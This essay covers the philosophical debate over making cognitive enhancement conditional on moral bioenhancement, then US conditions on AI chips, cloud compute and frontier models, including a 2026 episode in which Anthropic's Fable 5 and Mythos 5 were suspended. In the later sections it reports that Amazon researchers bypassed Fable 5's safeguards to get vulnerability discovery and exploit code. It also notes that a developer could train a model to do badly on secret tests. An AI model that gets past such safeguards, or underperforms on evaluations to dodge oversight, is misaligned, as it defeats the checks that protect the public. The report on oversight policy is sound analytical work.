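Harris called the first claim totally implausible. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a plane carrying 290 people, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved everyone on board within moments. Vaccines can also save lives about as fast as a gunman can take them. Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that few people ever get a chance like Schuringa's, whereas any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Their reply is convincing for people acting alone, and the argument only has to hold for them. The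 campaign that eradicated smallpox, by contrast, took ten years and had to reach every country.

Persson and Savulescu broadened the argument in their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. According to the *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), the threats include climate change and other environmental damage as well as weapons. These threats come largely from ordinary people, who evolved in small groups and care most about the near future and those close to them. The case for moral enhancement therefore no longer depends on a few malevolent people.

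Persson and Savulescu describe their proposal as cautious in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), which largely summarises the book. They accept that people could misuse biomedical moral enhancement, that it would have to accompany education and legal reform, and that nobody knows whether researchers will find safe and effective methods. They mainly call for research. Gibson says their later work moved away from universal compulsion, but the 2017 paper still allows that it could be right to impose moral enhancement without consent, particularly on children.

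### Would waiting defeat its own purpose?

The kind of moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu want would require major scientific advances. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, observed that cognitive enhancement might make those advances possible. Holding back cognitive enhancement would then delay moral enhancement as well as the dangers it is meant to address. Fenton concluded that Persson and Savulescu had overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits.

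Harris added that during the wait, people would go on dying from diseases that better science might have cured. Moral enhancement also does nothing about asteroids and little about incompetence. On incompetence, Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots.

Persson and Savulescu answered that they had never asked anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They said that doing so would hardly be coherent if cognitive enhancement might be needed to find moral enhancement in time. They proposed to pursue both, and to direct some of the accelerated research towards moral enhancement. As for incompetence, they had claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary for safety, not sufficient.

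This reply deals with Fenton's dilemma, but it weakens the condition. If cognitive enhancement can go ahead as long as somebody is researching moral enhancement, the condition applies to research programmes rather than users. A malevolent person could get cognitive enhancement at any time during the decades the research might take.

### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong, and with it the possibility of virtue. He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people deserve no credit for behaving well if they could not have behaved badly.

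Persson and Savulescu reply that the objection fails on either of the main views of free will. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that leads them to act for moral reasons more often would leave them as free as people who are virtuous by nature. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing fully determines, the treatment can only influence people, and their freedom limits how well it works. The second half of this reply is less secure because it assumes that a treatment could not remove the indeterminacy itself.

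Persson and Savulescu also devised a thought experiment called the God Machine, a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind, without the person noticing, just before or after the person decides to commit murder, torture or rape. People can still commit lesser wrongs. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that the machine takes nothing important from someone who never decides to do such things. They compare that person to somebody who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it blocks bad decisions without improving anyone's motives.

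### The power of the enhancers

In 2013 the philosopher Robert Sparrow moved the argument from free will to politics in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, the God Machine would make everyone unfree, including people who never gave it a reason to act.

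Sparrow thinks the same problem would arise with real drugs if some people gave them to others. A teacher who tries to improve a child's character works mostly through language, and owes the child reasons that the child could in principle dispute. A drug works whether or not the patient agrees with the reasons for it. Sparrow accepts that people can drug themselves without this loss of freedom.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as more moral. Sparrow expects dictators and oligarchs to claim that science has shown they are morally superior, and thinks that even a fraudulent science of moral enhancement could produce results that are hard to disprove. A licensing body that made cognitive enhancement conditional on moral enhancement would have similar power, because it would decide who counted as good enough.

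Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that imperfect people would have to run any programme, which they call the bootstrapping problem. They reply that laws and child-rearing already involve coercion, and that failing to try is riskier. They also suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the God Machine prevents. But some acts would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would stop assembly members from deciding to remove them. That seems to strengthen Sparrow's objection, since the public could not take back all the machine's power.

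Sparrow's alternative is social justice and better institutions. He argues that a society with institutions strong enough to prevent abuse of moral enhancement would probably not need it. His argument is more persuasive for war and climate change, which depend on politics, than for a single person with an engineered virus.

### Can anyone separate the two?

Harris argues that cognitive enhancement is the best available form of moral enhancement. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, and education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it without drugs. Suppressing hostile emotions directly could do damage, because a decent person should feel a strong aversion to someone who tortures the innocent.

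Persson and Savulescu agree that reasoning matters, but point out that people often fail to do what they know is right. They doubt that better reasoning would help with this weakness of will. They also suspect that anti-racism is often a façade, and cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence of what it can hide. In their view, reasoning should settle how far sympathy ought to extend and what justice requires, and biomedical methods could then strengthen the motivation to act accordingly.

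Carter and Gordon (2014) make a deeper objection in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They define each kind of enhancement by its aim. Cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than knowledge. Their example is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he cannot make everyday decisions. He knows many facts but lacks practical wisdom, or knowing how to live well. Carter and Gordon hold that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, so anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement, properly understood, is already aiming at some moral improvement. They therefore consider the project less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose. Aiming at moral enhancement likewise means aiming at some cognitive improvement, since moral flourishing requires certain cognitive abilities.

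However, the aim of an enhancement does not determine its effects. A drug that improved only concentration would help poisoners as well as doctors. Carter and Gordon could reply that such a drug is not true cognitive enhancement, but people would take it anyway, and it is the sort of thing Persson and Savulescu fear.

Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) reach a similar conclusion from psychology in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*. They argue that cognitive and moral abilities depend on each other in practice, so that a longer attention span, for instance, can improve moral behaviour. If so, a regulator could not classify every drug as either a cognitive or a moral enhancer. Cognitive enhancement would still not guarantee moral improvement.

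### Those who need it most

Persson and Savulescu originally favoured compulsion because the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. Even well-meaning people have a reason to hold back, because someone who becomes more generous towards strangers makes the sacrifice alone and may be exploited, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer world. Demand also looks weak. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* cites a survey of 19 traits that biomedical methods might one day improve, in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

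A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters who receives moral enhancement. Suppose moral motivation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and only people more than five standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) below today's average would commit mass murder if they could. In a population of eight billion, that is about 2,300 people. A treatment that raised everyone by 0.2 standard deviations would reduce the number to about 800. If everyone except those 2,300 took it, the number would not change.

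Universal treatment would therefore cut the number of would-be mass murderers by about two-thirds, even with a small effect on each person. But it would still leave 800, and Persson and Savulescu themselves argue that a very few are enough to endanger everyone. Harris objects that they want to eliminate a risk with a method that could at best reduce it.

Gibson proposes a voluntary alternative modelled on vaccination. Vaccinating enough people protects the rest by leaving too few new hosts for an infection to keep spreading. If immoral behaviour also spreads from person to person, morally enhancing enough volunteers might slow its spread among those who refuse. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share that needs protection is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. If each person who took up a behaviour passed it on to three others, two-thirds of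 the population would have to volunteer. The model works badly if those who refuse mostly associate with one another, as members of a violent sect might, or if someone decides to commit mass murder without anyone's influence.

### Moral enhancement as an entry requirement

The proposal closest to conditional access is Gordon and Ragonese's two-stage scheme in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), which aims to limit the danger without holding back the science that moral enhancement needs. In the first stage, only researchers working on moral enhancement could use new cognitive enhancers, and only after psychological profiling. The second stage would begin only once these researchers had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement. Members of the general population could then use cognitive enhancement if they had already volunteered for moral enhancement.

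Gordon and Ragonese argue that a small, carefully chosen group of researchers is very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity, because such people are so rare. At the rate of about one person in 3.5 million used above, a random group of 1,000 would have roughly a one in 3,500 chance of including one. But researchers are not a random group, and someone with destructive plans would have a motive to join. The profiling would add little protection, because character tests are poor at finding rare offenders.

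They also concede that the drugs could leak to the public and that developing them makes this more likely, but they consider this risk smaller than the risk of going without moral enhancement.

The second stage has an advantage over a character test because it aims to change applicants, not just sort them. If the moral enhancement worked, a malevolent person who took it to get cognitive enhancement would stop being malevolent, so the grantor would not have to identify malevolent people. This stage would also give people a selfish reason to accept moral enhancement, which helps with the uptake problem.

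Making cognitive enhancement conditional on moral enhancement would work only if the moral treatment is effective in the people who most need it and they actually take it. A clinic could confirm a single injection or a genetic change, but a daily pill is easy to stop taking. Someone determined to avoid the moral treatment could also try to buy the cognitive enhancer illegally or go without it.

### Licences, taxes and professional duties

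The philosopher Veljko Dubljević has proposed a more modest scheme for existing stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. His economic disincentives model would let healthy adults legally use certain stimulants for enhancement, but would discourage them by making this expensive and inconvenient. To get the required licence, users would have to take a course on the drug's effects and risks and pass an exam. They would also have to get regular medical checks, carry extra insurance and pay taxes on the drug.

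An authority could verify nearly all of these conditions. An exam can test whether someone understands the side effects, and an insurer can confirm that a policy exists. But the conditions mainly protect the user's health and limit the pressure on others to keep up. They do nothing to stop a licensed user from using improved cognition for bad ends. A licence holder could also give pills to a friend, and the fees would be hardest on people with little money.

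Filippo Santoni de Sio, Nadira Faulmüller and Nicole Vincent argue in *How Cognitive Enhancement Can Change Our Duties* (2014) that if safe, reliable and effective enhancers existed, people in highly responsible jobs might in some circumstances have a duty to use them. For example, if a pill reliably prevented mistakes in the tenth hour of an operation, a surgeon who declined it would be exposing the patient to an avoidable risk.

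Here the responsibility comes first and creates a reason to take the drug, whereas in Dubljević's scheme the user accepts obligations in order to get it. A related argument is that an enhanced person has greater duties afterwards. Someone who can stay alert all night has less excuse for a mistake caused by tiredness, so a hospital or court might reasonably expect more of them. These duties concern conduct at work, which a hospital can observe without assessing the surgeon's character. However, a duty to take a drug can lead employers to pressure even someone with a good medical reason to refuse.

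### What the drugs do

Existing drugs enhance cognition much less than either side of the philosophical debate imagines. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined trials in people who were not sleep-deprived and measured effects in standard deviations. The last column below converts these into the position an average person would reach among 100 people who had taken a placebo, assuming a normal distribution.

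| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Average person moves from 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 55th |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 58th |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None detected | No detectable change |

Methylphenidate had larger effects on particular abilities, with 0.43 on recall and 0.42 on sustained attention. These results come from laboratory tests, and the drugs may affect complex work differently. In a 2023 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, 40 people took the same three drugs or a placebo and tried to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, they put in more effort but chose less well.

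Current drugs have such small effects that they give little support to either the claim that cognitive enhancement will give more people access to new weapons or Harris's hope that it will greatly speed up cures. Both positions depend on much stronger methods that do not yet exist.

The evidence on moral enhancers is weaker still. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, became the leading candidate after a 2005 experiment found that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more willing to trust a stranger with money. A 2020 replication by Declerck and colleagues, with 677 participants, found no overall effect. Persson and Savulescu themselves cite experiments in which people given oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race to save a group than to sacrifice someone of their own race. Oxytocin may therefore strengthen loyalty to one's own group, which is close to the opposite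 of what Persson and Savulescu want.

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly argues that brain stimulation is likely to change only specific abilities that contribute to moral behaviour, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy, for example, might make someone kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders.

Persson and Savulescu's most concrete example is hormonal treatment that lowers paedophiles' sex drive and so their risk of offending. The treatment targets one dangerous desire in people already known to have it. It does not make them more altruistic or just, and Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that it also takes away sexual enjoyment.

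### Could a licence test measure moral character?

A licensing authority would first have to decide what to measure, and studies of the beta-blocker propranolol show how hard that is. Carter and Gordon cite two by Terbeck and colleagues. One found that the drug reduced unconscious racial bias, and the other found that it made people less willing to endorse harming one person for the greater good. Most people would call the first effect an improvement, but whether the second is one depends on which moral theory is correct. Philosophers have not settled that question, so an examiner who scored people on their willingness to endorse such harm would be taking a side.

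Sparrow observes that feelings which lead to good conduct in one setting can lead to bad conduct in another. For example, compassion for someone in the courtroom may tempt a judge to be unfair to someone who is absent. A questionnaire about empathy would not measure how a person's feelings affect their conduct in different settings.

Gordon and Ragonese would let psychologists choose the measures, and would look only for deeply dangerous people, not for ordinary moral flaws. That makes it easier to decide what to measure but makes the base-rate problem worse. In their second stage, the authority could confirm that an applicant had taken a moral enhancement, but because it lacks a measure of character, it could not tell whether the treatment had worked on that applicant. It would have to rely on trials in other people.

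## What conditions do governments attach to chips, cloud computing and models?

Governments that control access to advanced AI ask where a buyer is based, who owns it and how much computing power it wants. They rarely try to judge anyone's character. Until 2026 their conditions applied mostly to hardware, because chips have to be made and shipped, and inspectors can in principle count them. In June 2026 the US government set a condition on who could use two AI models, and their developer switched both off for everyone the same day.

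### Checking who rents computing power

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would require cloud companies to check customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as banks check people who open accounts. The government would set the threshold high enough that ordinary customers would not be affected. Cloud companies would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Companies could also refuse customers or cut them off later.

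A threshold based on training compute could affect only a few cloud customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, the run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost roughly $140 million. Cloud companies could check customers of that size thoroughly without burdening other customers.

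A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 6,400 chips from each of five companies. The companies or the government would have to combine their records to notice this. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to keep adjusting it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous projects but also more harmless ones.

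In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and certify every year that they were doing so. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have ordered them to restrict or close particular accounts. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), added the requirement to report AI training.

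Commerce had not made the rule final when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order survived, so the department could still require identity checks, but the duty to report AI training had lost its main legal basis. The proposal was also difficult in practice, because companies would have to do some check on every customer to find out who was foreign.

A Chinese company that is barred from buying an advanced chip can often rent one in a data centre abroad. Commerce does not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled hardware and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senator Dave McCormick's office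 (2025) had announced a Senate version in December. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. If it becomes law, Commerce will have to decide which customers need a licence and what evidence they must provide.

Two members of the House introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would make reporting mandatory.

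The annual defence bill is probably the quickest way for any of these bills to become law. By October 2026 the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), it was the first time he had done so, and members of his committee want the measures in the final defence bill.

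### Conditions on buying chips

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration announced worldwide conditions on chips, usually called the diffusion rule. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

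Companies could buy more chips by becoming "verified end users". They had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff, and report regularly to Commerce. An American or allied company that wanted to build around the world under this status also had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. The rule would also have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

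In May 2025, two days before most of these duties would have begun, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Since then, the US has set conditions mainly through licences for particular sales and agreements with particular governments.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department changed its policy on exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is not the company's newest. It had refused such sales by default, and now considers each application individually. Some of the conditions are much easier for the department to check than others.

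| Condition on H200 sales to China | How Commerce could check it |
|---|---|
| A laboratory in the United States tests the chip's performance | Read the laboratory's results before the chip leaves |
| Sales to China stay below half of the product's American sales | Compare the seller's records |
| American customers have enough supply | Rely largely on the seller's certification |
| The buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use | Ask the buyer, or inspect it in China |
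| Nobody uses the chip for military purposes | Watch how the chip is used, which Commerce cannot normally do |

The US government can more easily check that buyers meet the conditions protecting American supply than the conditions limiting what they do with the chips. It can also collect a 25% tariff because the chips pass through the United States for testing, but the tariff provides no evidence about the buyer.

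In the Gulf, the conditions fall more heavily on the buyer. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms. The Emirates had also agreed in May 2025 to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. Anyone can see whether a data centre exists, but the investment condition would not stop someone in Abu Dhabi from letting a Chinese company use the chips.

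### Smuggling and location checks

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that exporters and officials know little about what happens to chips after delivery.

Criminal cases give more detail about smuggling methods. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over server sales worth about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group sent many of the servers on to China and set up thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors wouldn't notice the real ones were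 missing.

The Chip Security Act, a proposed bill, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, and reports that negotiators are considering adding the Act to the defence bill. Commerce would have to impose the requirement within a year of enactment, and could choose between several mechanisms, including periodic audits and remote location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the bill, arguing that inspections should be random or come at very short notice because a buyer can otherwise move incriminating equipment first. The allegation about dummy servers supports that argument.

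A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply, and a smuggler cannot shorten that time because no signal travels faster than light. However, a slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, and the method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

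In July, China's government denounced a move to add three export control measures to the US defence bill, calling the move a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's approach to models was voluntary at first. An earlier draft of Trump's executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the administration dropped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June.

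The order told officials to do two things within 60 days. They had to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

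- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Companies face no penalty for staying out, but may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice. It added that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, because the benchmark is secret.

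The disclaimer did not limit powers that the government already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

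Americans could still legally use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers. The table compares what the government allowed at each stage with what Anthropic provided.

| Date | What the government allowed | What Anthropic provided |
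|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Both models, without special conditions | Fable 5 to the public, Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Both models, but not to foreign nationals | Neither model to any customer |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners; no change for Fable 5 | Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations as it restored their access |
| 30 June | Both models, with export controls lifted | Fable 5 to the public from 1 July; Mythos 5 still to approved organisations |

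The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the partial clearance in a letter, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards and is more dangerous in the wrong hands. The government could approve Mythos 5's users by name but had no list of approved users for Fable 5.

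OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the administration's request, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The company released the model more widely on 9 July. The order of 2 June had ruled out a licensing requirement, but within a month the government was approving individual customers of two companies.

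The Trump administration lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

### What Anthropic changed

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it said blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

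Blocked requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's tests, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those tests are right, the new safeguard did little to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. The safeguard is more useful if the same technique would have led Fable 5 to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic also published four commitments:

1. It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
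2. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
4. It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The government can easily tell whether Anthropic has provided staff or computing power. The first two commitments depend more on Anthropic's judgement, because Anthropic will usually be the first to know whether a model is a material advance or whether a jailbreak is significant.

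It is uncertain which of these steps the government required. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but Wingrove and Metz wrote on 27 June that it was unclear what this involved. The classifier is the most likely requirement, because Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government on it. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Another company facing a similar order could not tell from this account what it would have to do.

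### Was the order justified?

The government did not publish its reasoning, but a serious case for acting is easy to make. Only Fable 5's safeguards stop the public from using the full capabilities of Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had got past some of those safeguards within three days of the release, and British testers had made progress towards a more general bypass. Waiting for a successful attack would have meant acting too late, and a temporary suspension is easier to reverse than the theft of a database or damage to a power grid.

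This argument does not explain why the order depended on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while the order covered a security engineer at a British bank. A nationality condition would better fit the purpose of keeping foreign intelligence services away from the model, but they can recruit Americans or use stolen accounts. Export control law deals with foreign access, so the condition may have reflected Commerce's legal powers more than the risk the department was trying to reduce.

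Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

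Anthropic also objected to the process, saying on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. The objection to the process is the stronger of Anthropic's two because the government has not published a standard that would resolve it.

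Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. It might score high on the last, since Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The companies would still have to agree on how to combine the four scores, and the government would have to decide what total justifies an order.

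Without a published standard, the administration's motives were also open to suspicion. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon for months over limits on the military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Similar restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence that the administration was not simply punishing Anthropic. But outsiders can't properly test either explanation without published criteria.

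### When nobody can check the condition

The order of 12 June was formally a condition on access, but it amounted to a ban in practice because Anthropic could not tell who met the condition. The company could be sure of complying only by refusing everyone.

Checking users' identities would not have solved the problem quickly. Many common documents, such as an American driving licence, do not establish citizenship. A business account may cover thousands of employees of different nationalities. Companies also build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of people Anthropic never deals with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to trace these indirect connections as well as direct logins. It called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular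 frontier model.

The order allowed no exceptions, so even a good nationality check would have failed to meet it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million users and half were foreign nationals, a check that wrongly passed 1% of the foreign nationals would still have let in a million people whom the order excluded. To expect fewer than one violation, Anthropic would have needed an error rate below one in 100 million.

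Governments can avoid this result by requiring reasonable effort instead of perfect compliance. American banks, for example, must verify a customer's identity to the extent that is reasonable and practicable. The Chip Security Act similarly calls for reliable location checks "to the maximum extent practicable". A later start date would also have helped, because with a few weeks' notice Anthropic could have restored access first to companies that had already checked their staff's citizenship for other export rules. If a threat is severe enough, a few weeks is too long to leave a dangerous model available, but the government could then openly order a temporary shutdown instead of imposing a condition that the company has no way to check.

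The clearance of 26 June used a better condition. Commerce allowed Anthropic to serve certain trusted partners, so Anthropic can quickly check whether an organisation is on the approved list. The government now makes the difficult judgement about which organisations deserve to be on it.

### The framework since August

Officials presented the voluntary framework to companies at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline in the June order. The companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

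Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day government review, which would involve officials from several agencies, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training could change what a test had measured.

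The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials therefore get an early look at closed models but no comparable look at open ones, even though developers cannot withdraw an open model once they have released it.

The NSA has taken a leading part in the testing. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Some cooperation began before the framework existed. Google said in July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model with the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to using "secret, voluntary rules" for such an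 important technology.

The government has a fair argument for keeping the tests secret. If it published the questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation, or an attacker could learn which skills officials consider most dangerous. This does not justify hiding the procedure, because publishing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it would not reveal any questions.

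The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued several agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month about producing documents. But around the start of November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

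Participation remains voluntary and the framework has no penalties of its own, but companies now know that Commerce can shut down access to a model within hours, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate. The threat works only if the government is willing to carry it out, and another shutdown would disrupt every business that depends on the model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for giving the NSA's director authority both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the government able to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff could work with classified material, and the centres don't rely on AI companies for money. But they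 do rely on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that organisations know before applying what they have to show.

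## What do developers promise before going further, and have they kept their word?

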